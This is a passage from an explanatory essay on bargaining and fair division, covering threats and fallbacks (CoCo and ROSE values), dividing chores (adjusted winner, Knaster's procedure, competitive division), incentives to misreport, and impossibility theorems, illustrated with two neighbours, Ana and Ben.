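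Equal return on cost doesn't agree with the other rules once money is involved. With ten favours each, Ana's benefits are 40 and her costs are 20, while Ben's are 60 and 10. If we count Ben's payment as a further cost to him, the two returns are equal when he pays €12.75. If we instead subtract it from his benefits, they are equal when he pays €26.67. Only the accounting differs, so Ana and Ben would have to agree on it before they could use the rule.

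## Threats and disagreement about what is fair

So far, Ana and Ben have each gained nothing if they fail to agree. Changing that fallback usually changes the deal. With the original numbers in euros and money to spare, they do ten favours each, which creates €70, and Ben pays Ana €15 so that both gain €35. If Ana's fallback is f and Ben's is F, an equal split of what the deal adds gives them:

- Ana: (70 + f − F) / 2
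- Ben: (70 + F − f) / 2

Only the difference between the fallbacks affects how much each person gets. If Ben could gain €20 a month by exchanging favours with another neighbour instead, he gets €45 from his deal with Ana. He also gets €45 if his own fallback stays at zero and he finds a way to make Ana's fallback €20 worse.

Suppose Ben takes up the drums and doesn't mind when he practises, but practising at night would cost Ana €20 a month in lost sleep. If he threatens to do so unless they reach a deal, her gain falls from €35 to €25. They still do ten favours each and Ben never drums at night, but he now pays her only €5. The threat would be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt him too, provided it hurt her more. If he would lose €6 worth of sleep himself, his gain would still be €42.

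Without payments, the effect of a threat depends on the bargaining rule. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the threat raises the number of favours Ana does from 7.78 to 9.06. Under the Nash solution, Ana and Ben still do ten favours each until the threatened harm exceeds €180, because any further concession would cost Ana four times what Ben would gain.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between two kinds of bargaining. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens without a deal. With variable threats, each party can choose how to retaliate and commit to doing it. Ben's drums change the bargaining from fixed threats to variable threats.

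### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier responds by restricting what can count as a fallback. His Lockean proviso compares each person's position with the one they would have if the other person weren't there. Night drumming would leave Ana €20 worse off than if she had no neighbour. Ben doesn't need to drum at night to protect his own position, since he can practise in the afternoon. The proviso therefore rules out the threat, the fallback returns to zero and Ben pays €15 again. He may still refuse to do favours, because that leaves Ana where she would be without him.

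The answer changes if Ben works all day and can only practise at night. If no one lived next door, he could drum whenever he liked, so giving it up would leave him worse off than having no neighbour. The proviso then seems to let him treat drumming at night as the starting point for bargaining, and Ana may have to pay him to stop.

Gauthier wanted to show that even people who care only about themselves have reason to respect the proviso. He argued that others can often recognise someone who is out to exploit them, and will refuse to cooperate. But if Ana refuses to deal with Ben, she loses €20 instead of gaining €25, so she can deter him only if he believes she would accept that loss. And if Ana had nothing to offer, Ben would have no reason to care whether she refused. So although the proviso is appealing as a principle of fairness, it gives the least protection to people whose help nobody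 needs.

### Counting threats in full

Kalai and Kalai take the opposite approach. Their cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, applies to two people who can pay each other, and it breaks their situation into two imaginary games. In the cooperative game, both want the largest possible total, and each gets half of it. In the competitive game, each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, and the loser pays the winner half the margin. If u is Ana's payoff and U is Ben's, Ana's CoCo value is

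½ × (the largest possible u + U) + ½ × (the value to her of a contest over u − U).

In the simplest example, one player can give up $1 so that the other receives $3. The total gain is $2, so each should get $1. The first player could decline and lose nothing, so the contest ends in a tie and the equal shares need no adjustment. The second player therefore pays the first $2.

Half of Ana and Ben's total is €35. In the contest, Ben drums all night and neither does the other any favours, since a favour would help the opponent. Ben wins by €20, so €10 of Ana's half goes to him. Ana ends up with €25 and Ben with €45, as before.

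Kalai and Kalai show that several older rules for variable threats, including one that Nash published in 1953, give the same result as the CoCo value when people can make payments. They offer the value mainly as advice to an arbitrator, not as a description of how people bargain. But an arbitrator who follows this advice rewards people for being able to do harm. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that someone who acquires an option that they don't care about, but that the other person would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. This gives everyone a reason to look for worse things they could do to others.

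Diffractor blames the axiom that having more options never leaves you worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If you then get a steering wheel, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time. The axiom doesn't distinguish harm that someone can't help from harm they choose. Ana might pay to soundproof her wall if Ben's baby cried all night, but that doesn't mean she should pay Ben not to drum.

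A natural repair is to define the fallback as what each person would really do if talks broke down. If drumming at night costs Ben a cent, he wouldn't do it, and the threat disappears. But if it is worth a cent to him, he would, and the full €20 counts again, so a tiny change in his tastes moves the payment by about €10. There may also be several pairs of fallbacks that neither person would want to depart from, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose among them. One reader doubted the whole idea, because someone who can choose any policy in advance might choose to carry out threats for the sake of a useful reputation.

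### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two people who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. A coin toss decides who has the initiative.
2. The person with the initiative chooses an action and expects the other to respond selfishly. They pay the other just enough to do what is best for the pair instead, and claim whatever is left.
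3. The other person guarantees them that amount, proposes the plan with the largest total, and keeps the rest.
4. Each person's ROSE value is their average over the two results of the toss.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose how many favours to do. If Ana has the initiative, she does none and pays Ben his cost of €10 for ten favours worth €40 to her, a gain of €30. Ben then proposes that she do ten favours as well, guarantees her the €30 and keeps the other €40. If Ben has the initiative, he pays Ana €20 for ten favours worth €60 to him, which gives him €40, and she gets the remaining €30. Either way, Ana gains €30 and Ben gains €40, so Ben pays Ana €10 overall.

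In effect, each party buys the other's favours at cost. One reader objected that this would ruin a baker whose bread is already baked. He can only hand it over or throw it away, so a customer needs to offer him only one cent. The reply is that the baker should phone the customer before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she can promise $2.02 for the days when she does. This covers the baker's costs, but it leaves him almost no profit and relies on the customer keeping her word. The gains are split more evenly when no trade can happen until both sides agree on a price. In that case, according to Diffractor, an item worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other sells for $9, as under the usual bargaining rules.

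ROSE resists threats in the sense that a party gains nothing from being able to destroy another's gains regardless of what the other does. If Ben drums every night whether or not Ana helps him, she is €20 worse off either way, and he still has to pay her €20 for her ten favours. If he enjoyed night drumming enough to pay €1 for it, his ROSE value would rise by only €1.

Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still work. Suppose Ben drums at night only in months when Ana does fewer than ten favours. Refusing now costs her €20, as much as doing the favours, so when Ben has the initiative he gets them for nothing. He gains €60 and leaves her €10. Nothing changes when Ana has the initiative, so on average she gets €20 and he gets €50.

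| What Ben can do | CoCo (Ana, Ben) | ROSE (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| No drums | €35, €35 | €30, €40 |
| Drum every night, harm of €20 | €25, €45 | €30, €40 |
| Drum only if she doesn't help, harm of €20 | €25, €45 | €20, €50 |
| Drum only if she doesn't help, harm of €200 | −€65, €135 | €20, €50 |

The last two rows assume that Ben could also drum unconditionally. Under ROSE, a threat can earn Ben no more than he gets out of it directly, which here is ten free favours. Under CoCo, his reward grows with the harm to Ana, and in the last row she would be much better off if she had never met him.

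A rule probably can't ignore conditional threats altogether, because ordinary exchange is conditional too. "I'll drive you to the airport if you babysit" has the same form as "I'll drum unless you babysit". In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that a threat makes the status quo worse, while an offer improves it. But using this test requires defining the status quo, which was the original problem.

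Diffractor also derives a rough test for everyday use. A deal should be better for both people than tossing a coin and giving the winner their favourite deal among those the loser would accept. With the original numbers and no payments, the toss is worth 18.3 to Ana and 27.5 to Ben. One for one passes easily. Equal gains gives Ben exactly what the toss does. Equal return on cost fails because it gives him only 24.6.

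### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Ana and Ben may agree on the fallback and still have different ideas of fairness. If Ana insists on equal gains, Ben insists on equal numbers of favours, and neither will take less, they get nothing. If Ana always gives in, Ben has a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that suit him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, proposes a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. You may accept a deal you consider unfair, but only if the other person also does worse than under the deal you consider fair. In his example, both parties get 8 without cooperation. You think 12 each is fair, while the other person thinks you should get 11 and they should get 13. Accepting that deal would reward them for their view. Accepting 10 for you and 11 for them wouldn't, because they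 get less than 12, and you both still get more than 8.

When one person makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other can apply the same rule by accepting only some of the time. Suppose Ana thinks a fair deal would give each of them a gain of 10, and Ben offers a deal that gives him 15 and her 4. She should accept with a probability just below 10/15, or two thirds. Ben then expects slightly less than 10, so he would have done better to offer the deal she thinks is fair. Ana expects about 2.7. She would get 4 by always accepting, but then Ben would have no reason to offer her 10.

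If Ben sincerely believes that 15 for himself and 4 for Ana is fair, he will go on offering it. A third of the time they will get nothing, and on average they will get 12.7 in total, although his offer was worth 19 and hers would have been worth 20. They lose even more if Ana makes the offer and Ben follows the same rule. By his standard she deserves 4 and is asking for 10, so he accepts just under 40 per cent of the time, and each of them expects slightly less than 4. They lose much less when their views are close. If Ben offered 11 for himself and 9 for Ana, she would accept about 91 per cent of the time.

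In the discussion of the post, Armstrong suggested giving each person what the other considers fair for them. Ben would get 10 and Ana 4, which is better for her and no worse for him. But a reader pointed out that Ben would then get 10 however little he allowed Ana, so even slight spite would lead him to cut her share. Yudkowsky's version makes him lose at least a little for each step he takes away from what she considers fair.

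To choose the right probability, Ana needs to know what each deal is worth to Ben. Suppose he offers her a weekly lift that is worth €24 to her and costs him €4. If fair means equal gains, the price should be €14. But Ben says the lift costs him €10, so €17 looks fair. Ana therefore accepts €17 every time, and he gains €13 while she gains €7. If she had known his true cost, she would have accepted that price only about 77 per cent of the time.

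The usual bargaining rules are no safer. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) shows that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any outcome that both sides prefer to no deal. The liar does this mainly by claiming that the other outcomes would be worse than no deal. If both sides lie this way, they usually end up with no deal.

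Yudkowsky adds that Ana must account for Ben's other opportunities. If Ben can take his offer of 15 and 4 to a second neighbour when Ana refuses, and that neighbour also accepts two thirds of the time, he can expect 13.3 on average, more than a fair offer would give him. Ana would then have to refuse more often to deter him.

Ben also has to consider her likely response when he makes his demand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that when conflict is costly enough, each side has an incentive to commit to demanding nearly everything before it knows what the other will do. If Ben has already committed himself, Ana's refusals hurt them both without changing his demand. Her rule is therefore more useful among people who meet often and can learn that she refuses unfair offers than against a stranger with a fixed demand.

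### When a better starting position hurts

Armstrong's *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that takes account of power. He imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that owns at most one leaf. The rule sets each side's utility at 0 for its starting position and at 1 for what it would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. It then picks the outcome with the largest sum of the two utilities. The republic could gain at most a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, so a leaf for the republic counts as much as a galaxy for the slug. The republic's wishes therefore dominate, as Armstrong intended.

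Readers soon found that the rule gives strange results when the two sides are nearly equal. Suppose Ana has €1,100 in savings, Ben has €1,000, and each values every euro equally. Ana could gain at most €1,000 and Ben at most €1,100, so each euro counts slightly more when it goes to her. The rule picks the largest sum, which gives her all €2,100. Now suppose that before they bargain, someone offers to give Ana €50 and Ben €250. Both would be richer, but Ben would now have more than Ana, €1,250 to her €1,150. The rule would then give him everything, so Ana should turn the offer down.

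In the discussion of *Gains from trade*, Armstrong defended the risk of losing by arguing that people who know nothing about their future partners can expect to gain more from deals that hurt the other side than they lose from deals that hurt them. Another reader replied that most people have a rough idea of how they compare with their likely partners. Allowing only deals that benefit both sides would protect Ana's and Ben's savings. Setting the starting position before the gift arrives would remove Ana's reason to refuse it.

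The equal split has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose that if Ana and Ben's arrangement broke down, a new neighbour would exchange favours with either of them, for a gain of €5 a month to Ana and €25 to Ben. Both fallbacks improve, but Ben's improves by €20 more, so Ana's gain from dealing with Ben falls from €35 to €25, just as it did when he threatened her with the drums.

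## Dividing a list of chores, and getting honest valuations

So far, Ana and Ben have each traded one kind of favour. People who share a home, a club or an office more often face a list of different jobs, and they can all gain if each job goes to someone who doesn't mind it much. Suppose Ana and Ben put on a monthly lunch for their street, which involves cooking, cleaning and keeping the accounts. Each spreads 100 points over the jobs, giving more points to those they find more of a burden.

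| Job | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60 | 20 |
| Cleaning | 30 | 40 |
| Accounts | 10 | 40 |

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) reports that tens of thousands of people have entered points like these on fair-division websites such as Spliddit. The method is simple because it assumes that the burden of doing several chores is the sum of their separate burdens. If Ana could manage cooking or cleaning but not both on the same day, she couldn't express that with her points.

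### Tests of fairness

The usual tests for a division of burdens are:

- Proportional: each of n people bears at most 1/n of the total, by their own valuation. For Ana and Ben, that means at most 50 points.
- Envy-free: nobody would rather have someone else's share of the jobs.
- Equitable: everyone bears the same number of points, by their own valuation.

Splitting every job in half passes all of these tests, since each person bears 50. It is still a poor division, because Ana would gladly do all the accounts if Ben did all the cooking. A good division also has to be Pareto efficient.

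A proportional division between two people is always envy-free, because if Ana rates the burden of her share at 50 points or less out of 100, she must rate Ben's at 50 or more. A proportional division among three people can still cause envy. If Ana rates her share at 30 points and the other two at 10 and 60, her share is proportional, but she envies the person with the 10-point share.

Equitability involves a comparison between people. Giving each person 100 points treats the whole list as equally bad for both, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule measures each person's gain against their own best case. If Ana hates housework and Ben finds it relaxing, the equal totals hide a large difference in how much they mind the chores. The other two tests don't have this problem, because they judge Ana's share only by her own view of the shares.

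### Adjusted winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the adjusted winner procedure for two people dividing goods, such as a divorcing couple's property. In the example on NYU's *Adjusted Winner* site, each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Carol gets 65 of her points, and Bob gets 50 of his, including investments that they both valued equally. Carol then gives Bob part of what she won so that their totals are equal. Rubchinsky (2009) works through the same numbers in *Fair Division with Divisible and Indivisible Items*, where Carol gives Bob a sixth of the retirement account and each ends up with 56.7 points.

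For chores, we can run the procedure in reverse:

1. Give each job to the person who gave it fewer points. Ben gets the cooking, for a burden of 20. Ana gets the cleaning and the accounts, for a burden of 40.
2. Ana has the heavier load, so move work from her to Ben, starting with the job that relieves her most for each point it adds to his burden. Cleaning relieves her of 30 points and costs him 40, a ratio of 0.75. For the accounts, the ratio is only 0.25, so cleaning goes first.
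3. Stop when the burdens are equal. If Ana keeps a share s of the cleaning, this means 10 + 30s = 20 + 40(1 − s), so s = 5/7.

Ana does the accounts and five sevenths of the cleaning, and Ben does everything else. Each bears 31.4 points, instead of the 50 they would each bear under an even split. Since the lunch is monthly, Ana can clean in five months out of every seven, so they don't need to share the cleaning on the day.

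The order in the second step makes the result efficient. Suppose Ana did some of the cooking and Ben did some of the cleaning. Ben could take over a tenth of the cooking, which would reduce Ana's burden by 6 and add 2 to his. In return, Ana could take over a tenth of the cleaning, which would reduce his burden by 4 and add 3 to hers. Both would be better off. To rule out such swaps, we can list the jobs from highest to lowest by the ratio of Ana's burden to Ben's (3 for cooking, 0.75 for cleaning and 0.25 for accounts) and draw a line, with Ben doing everything above it and Ana everything below. In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove for goods that this is the only procedure that is efficient and equitable and splits at most one item. They also mention a finding that the agreement Israel and Egypt reached during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close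 to what adjusted winner would have predicted.

The same idea works for larger groups. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call it the egalitarian rule, which selects an efficient division in which everyone bears the same fraction of their own total burden. For chores, exactly one set of burdens satisfies this rule, and it is better for everyone than an even split unless the even split was already efficient. However, another of their theorems implies that with four or more people, the rule must sometimes leave somebody envious.

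If nobody can split the jobs or take turns, there may be no division that is both equitable and efficient. Rubchinsky gives an example with five goods, three of them indivisible. One division gives each person 56.7 points. Another gives them 65 and 62, so insisting on equality would leave both with less.

### Knaster's procedure

If money can change hands, one person can take a whole item and compensate the other. Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure for inheritances that starts with sealed bids. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Knaster inheritance procedure*, the highest bidder for an item pays their bid into a pool, each of the n heirs takes out 1/n of their own bid, and they share the remainder equally.

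Khovanova (2023), in *Dividing Chores*, gives the example of a divorcing couple with a portrait of Alice's grandfather. It is worth $10,000 to Alice and $2,000 to Bob. Alice pays $10,000 into a shared pot, and each takes out half of their own valuation, which is $5,000 for Alice and $1,000 for Bob. They split the remaining $4,000 equally. Overall, Alice gets the portrait and pays Bob $3,000. By her own valuation she has $7,000, and Bob has $3,000, so each has $2,000 more than half of what the portrait is worth to them.

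The $2,000 is a quarter of the $8,000 difference between their valuations, and with two people the fraction is always a quarter. If the bids are V and v, with V the larger, the pool has V − V/2 − v/2 left after each person takes half of their own bid. That is half the difference between the bids, and they split it equally, so each gains more when their valuations are further apart.

For a chore, the lowest bidder does the job. Suppose someone has to clear the gutters of the hall where the lunch takes place, and Ana would need €20 to make up for the trouble while Ben would need €60. Each pays half of their own bid into a pot, €10 from Ana and €30 from Ben. Ana takes out €20 for doing the work, and they share the remaining €20 equally. Overall, Ben pays Ana €20. If each had done half the job, Ana's burden would have been €10 and Ben's €30. Instead, Ana's is zero and Ben's is €20, so each is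 better off by €10, a quarter of the €40 difference between their bids.

Knaster's procedure splits the gain equally, as the bargaining rules did when Ana and Ben could make payments, but here the fallback is an even split of the work. It has the same weakness as other rules that use money. According to the University of Northern Iowa's page, heirs may need more cash than they can easily raise. An heir who loves the family house but can't afford to pay for it may have to bid low and lose it.

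### Competitive division

Prices can help divide chores even when nobody has any money. In a competitive division, each job has a price in play money, and everyone has to earn the same amount. Each person picks the work they find least burdensome that earns that amount, and the prices must be set so that these choices cover every job exactly once.

Suppose cooking pays €30, cleaning €60 and accounts €20, so Ana and Ben must each earn €55. Ana bears half a point for each euro she earns from cleaning or accounts, but two points for each euro from cooking. She therefore does the accounts for €20 and seven twelfths of the cleaning for €35. Ben bears two thirds of a point for each euro he earns from cooking or cleaning, but two points for each euro from accounts. He therefore does all the cooking for €30 and the other five twelfths of the cleaning for €25. Every job gets done, and Ana bears 27.5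 points while Ben bears 36.7.

This method guarantees that nobody envies anyone else. Both people faced the same prices and had to earn the same amount, so Ana could have chosen Ben's jobs if she preferred them. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) list two further guarantees in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*. The division is efficient, and no group could do better by taking an equal share of every job and dividing that work among themselves.

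Unfortunately, other prices work too. Each row of the table is a competitive division with the same points and the same €55 to earn.

| Prices (cooking, cleaning, accounts) | Ana does | Ben does | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30, €60, €20 | Accounts, 7/12 of cleaning | Cooking, 5/12 of cleaning | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| €55, €41.25, €13.75 | Accounts, cleaning | Cooking | 40 | 20 |
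| €66, €33, €11 | Accounts, cleaning, 1/6 of cooking | 5/6 of cooking | 50 | 16.7 |

In the last row, Ana gains nothing over an even split and Ben gets all the benefit. He could defend this division by pointing out that they both face the same prices, and Ana could defend the first row in the same way.

Goods don't cause this problem, because their competitive division is the one with the largest product of the people's utilities, which gives a single answer that is easy to compute. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, a 2019 paper, explains why nothing so simple works for chores. The product is smallest, at zero, when one person does nothing. It is largest when people get the jobs they mind most. If Ana cooks and Ben does the rest, the product is 60 × 80 = 4,800. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest taking the largest product among efficient divisions only. For Ana and Ben, that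 is the first row, where the product is about 1,008.

Their suggestion settles which division to use, but small changes in people's points can still cause large jumps in who does what. In the 2016 paper, they prove that with four or more people, any rule that always gives a single efficient and envy-free division of chores must sometimes jump like this. The number of competitive divisions can also grow exponentially with the number of people and jobs. For three or more people, any efficient rule that guarantees proportional shares will sometimes make someone worse off when a job is removed from the list.

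Chores differ from goods, even though being excused from a chore is itself a good. The 2017 paper explains that there is a limit on how many exemptions one person can use, while ordinary goods have no such limit. If five people have to cover one job, there are four exemptions to hand out, but nobody can use more than one.

In November 2026, two groups independently settled how hard it is to find exact competitive prices for chores. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026) proved that the problem is as hard as any in CLS, a class of search problems for which no fast general method is known. Fast methods for goods have existed for years. The result matters little for a household, because exact prices are quick to find when either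 the number of people or the number of jobs is fixed, and good approximations are available for larger groups. Kroer and colleagues also found a fast method for a special case that could be quite common, in which each job has, say, a number of hours and an amount of heavy lifting, and people differ only in how much they mind each.

### Jobs that only one person can do

If jobs can't be split and no money changes hands, even a proportional division may not exist. With one job and two people, whoever does it will envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker test, envy-freeness up to one item. If Ana envies Ben, dropping one of her jobs must be enough to end her envy. If five jobs are equally easy for both of them, a three-two split passes.

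This test is easy to meet on its own but hard to combine with efficiency. In *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores*, Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2021) showed how to do both when each person sorts the jobs into easy and difficult ones, and a difficult job counts as the same number of easy ones for everyone. Such a division always exists, and their algorithm finds it quickly. The algorithm starts with an efficient division supported by prices, then moves jobs between people while adjusting the prices to keep the division efficient at every step.

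Sorting jobs into two piles is also much easier than giving each one a number of points. The piles can differ between people, so Ana can count cooking as difficult while Ben counts accounts. If people also want their own exchange rates, so that a difficult job counts as three easy ones for Ana and five for Ben, Ebadian and colleagues offer a different guarantee, called the maximin share. Suppose each person divided the jobs as evenly as they could into one bundle per person. Provided all the rates are whole numbers, nobody has to bear more than the worst bundle in their own division.

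*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) extended the main result to any costs that add up, which had been an open problem. The division always exists, but Mahara's fast method for finding it works only when the number of people is fixed. A stricter version of the test requires that Ana's envy disappear whichever of her jobs she drops, even the smallest. *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) shows that for any group of four or more people, some lists of chores have no division that passes this stricter test. This can happen with only three levels of difficulty. With only two levels, for some lists, every division that passes the stricter test is inefficient.

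### Dividing by contribution

All of these methods treat the numbers as measures of taste. In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the numbers sometimes measure what a person can produce with a resource, and that people who produce more should then get more. They base each person's claim on the Shapley value, which is the average amount by which the group's total output rises when that person joins, if people join one at a time in a random order and the group always makes the best use of its resources.

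Suppose Ana and Ben share ten hours of van time a month to collect donations for the lunch. Ana brings in €10 an hour and Ben €4. If Ana joins first, she adds €100 and Ben adds nothing, since she would raise more than he would in every hour. If Ben joins first, he adds €40 and Ana raises the total by €60. Averaged over the two orders, Ana contributes €80 and Ben €20.

They can match these figures exactly if Ana uses the van all the time and pays Ben €20. Without transfers, she would need eight hours to produce €80 and he would need five to produce €20, thirteen hours in all. Scaling both down to fit the ten hours available gives Ana 6.2 hours and Ben 3.8, so each gets 77 per cent of their Shapley value. An even split would give them five hours each.

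Bei and colleagues show that if extra resources are never worth more to a person than earlier ones, n people can always get at least 1/(ln n + 1) of their Shapley values, where ln is the natural logarithm. For ten people, that is about 30 per cent. In the worst case, no method can do much better, because the shortfall grows with ln n. The guarantee improves when each person can use only a limited amount, and the logarithm then depends on total demand compared with supply instead of the number of people. If value is proportional to the amount received, the shortfall also stays small when there are few types of people or when their productivities are similar.

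A division that gives everyone at least a certain fraction of their Shapley value also achieves at least that fraction of the largest possible total and of everyone's proportional share. But it can leave a lot of envy. Bei and colleagues illustrate the compromise with five research proposals competing for $200,000. Each can use up to $100,000, and they differ tenfold in value per dollar. An equal split produces 58 per cent of the greatest possible value, while their method produces 72 per cent and gives the best proposal about $62,000 and the worst about $29,000.

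They consider only goods, but the same averaging works for the cost of a job. For the gutters, Ben would pay Ana €30 instead of the €20 he would pay under Knaster's procedure. He would be no better off than if he had done half the work, and Ana would make a €10 profit. That seems fairer if she spent years learning to work on roofs than if she just happens not to mind heights.

Sharing according to contribution is also risky if people report their own numbers, because others can count the donations Ana collects but can't check how much she dislikes cooking.

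### Gaining by overstating a burden

Under adjusted winner, Ana, who does most of the cleaning and none of the cooking, can gain by overstating how much she minds cleaning and understating how much she minds cooking. The table shows the results if Ben reports honestly.

| Ana reports (cooking, cleaning, accounts) | Her share of the cleaning | Ana's true burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (honest) | 71% | 31.4 | 31.4 |
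| 50, 40, 10 | 63% | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 21, 40, 39 | 26% | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| 25, 65, 10 | 5%, plus all the cooking | 71.4 | 38.1 |

If Ana moves ten points from cooking to cleaning, her burden falls by 2.7 points and Ben's rises by 3.6. If she knows his points, she can do much better by almost copying them. The procedure then treats the two of them as nearly identical, so Ben's share seems no heavier than hers, even though she has the jobs she minds least. The last row shows the risk of exaggerating without knowing his points, as Ana overstates her dislike of cleaning so much that she ends up with the cooking.

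Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that small lies of this kind always benefit the liar under the egalitarian rule, as long as each job is still done by the same person or people. They call this the familiar bargaining tactic of exaggerating one's own concessions. Competitive division is harder to exploit. If Ana changes her points for a job she doesn't do, it has no effect unless the change is large, and whether she should overstate or understate the jobs she does do depends on everyone's points. Knaster's procedure is easy to exploit. Ben pays a quarter of the sum of the two bids, so if Ana knows that he will bid €60 for the gutters, she can bid €59 and get €29.75 instead of €20.

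Ben can exaggerate too. Aziz and colleagues studied what happens when two people divide goods using adjusted winner and both choose their reports strategically. A pair of reports is stable if neither person could gain by changing their own. There may be no stable pair, but a suitable tie-breaking rule guarantees one, and the resulting division is envy-free and efficient by the two people's true valuations. Their total satisfaction is at least three quarters of what honest reports would give. This is fairly reassuring for two people who know each other well, but an honest person with a strategic partner can still lose most of the benefit, as Ben does in the third row.

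### What no rule can achieve

Two theorems limit how well any rule can prevent lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the first in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick one outcome based on how everyone ranks the possibilities. If at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, then either someone can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking, or the rule has a dictator, a person who always gets their favourite of the outcomes that can win.

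The theorem doesn't imply that people will lie, or that they can always gain by lying. It also doesn't apply in several cases. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Tossing a coin and letting the winner choose doesn't either, and it falls outside the theorem because it uses chance. The theorem also assumes that any ranking is possible, but Ana always prefers doing less work, which restricts the rankings that she and Ben can have.

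That restriction doesn't help enough with chores. Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite a related result that, when valuations add up, no rule can treat identical people equally, be efficient, and always make honesty the best policy. Splitting every job in half gives no one a reason to lie, because it ignores what people report, but it leaves Ana and Ben with 50 points each instead of 31.4.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the second theorem in 1983. It applies to sales, so suppose Ana wants to pay Ben for a lift. Only he knows what it would cost him, and only she knows what it is worth to her. The two amounts are independent, each could lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that the lift is worthwhile. Then no arrangement can have all of these properties:

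- The lift happens exactly when it is worth more to Ana than it costs Ben.
- Each does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part, given what they know about their own value or cost.
- No outsider puts in money.

Suppose the lift's cost to Ben and its value to Ana are each equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €20. Ben names a price, Ana names an offer, and if the offer is at least as high as the price, they trade at the midpoint. If the lift would cost Ben €6, his best strategy is to ask for €9. If it is worth €9 to Ana, hers is to offer about €7.70, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. When both use their best strategies, the lift happens only if its value exceeds its cost by at least €5. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile lifts but still get 84 per cent of the possible gain, because the lifts they miss are the ones with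 the smallest gains. In this case, no other arrangement could give them a larger gain on average.

The theorem no longer applies if someone subsidises the exchange, if people have to take part, or if everyone knows that the lift is worth more than it costs. It also depends on who starts out with the job. Ben loses nothing by refusing to drive Ana, but he and Ana are equally responsible for the gutters, so he can't refuse to do anything about them. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that equal partners can divide what they jointly own efficiently and honestly if their valuations come from the same range of possibilities. The same reasoning applies to a job they jointly owe, so it is easier to get honest answers when people share responsibility from the start.

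### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein, in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), found a partial remedy that needs no money. It applies when people face many similar decisions, and it gives each person a fixed quota of times they can report a high cost. Ana can still lie about any one week, but if she says "high" in an easy week, she will have to say "low" in another.

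Suppose one of them has to lock up the hall each week. For each person, a given week is equally likely to be easy, with a cost of 1, or hard, with a cost of 3. Ideally, someone with an easy week would do it whenever possible. Someone with a hard week would then do it only when both have one, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average cost would be 1.5. But if they ask each other each week, both will always claim to have a hard week. They end up tossing a coin, and the average cost is 2.

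Now suppose they plan two weeks at a time, and each must call one week hard and the other easy. If they name different weeks as hard, each locks up in the week they called easy. If they name the same week, they toss a coin for each week. Overall, someone who calls a week easy has a three-quarters chance of having to lock up that week, compared with a quarter if they call it hard.

If Ana has one hard week and one easy one, telling the truth gives her an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Swapping the labels would give her 2.5, so she tells the truth. If both weeks are hard, she has to call one of them easy, and her expected cost is 3. If both are easy, it is 1. Her average cost over the two weeks is therefore 1.75. Ben's is the same, so their combined cost averages 1.75 per week, which means that linking just two decisions has removed half of the loss.

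With longer plans, the number of hard weeks is usually closer to half, so people don't have to misreport as often.

| Weeks planned together | Quota of "hard" weeks | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.54 |

The remaining loss is about 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of weeks, so planning four times as many weeks roughly halves it. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove more generally that the loss vanishes as the number of linked decisions grows, provided that the decisions are alike, costs add up across them, and each person's costs are independent from one decision to the next and independent of the other person's. Everyone must also know how often high costs occur, since this determines the quota. The method also works for sales, so two people who expect to bargain over many separate lifts can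 get close to the efficiency that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out for a single one.

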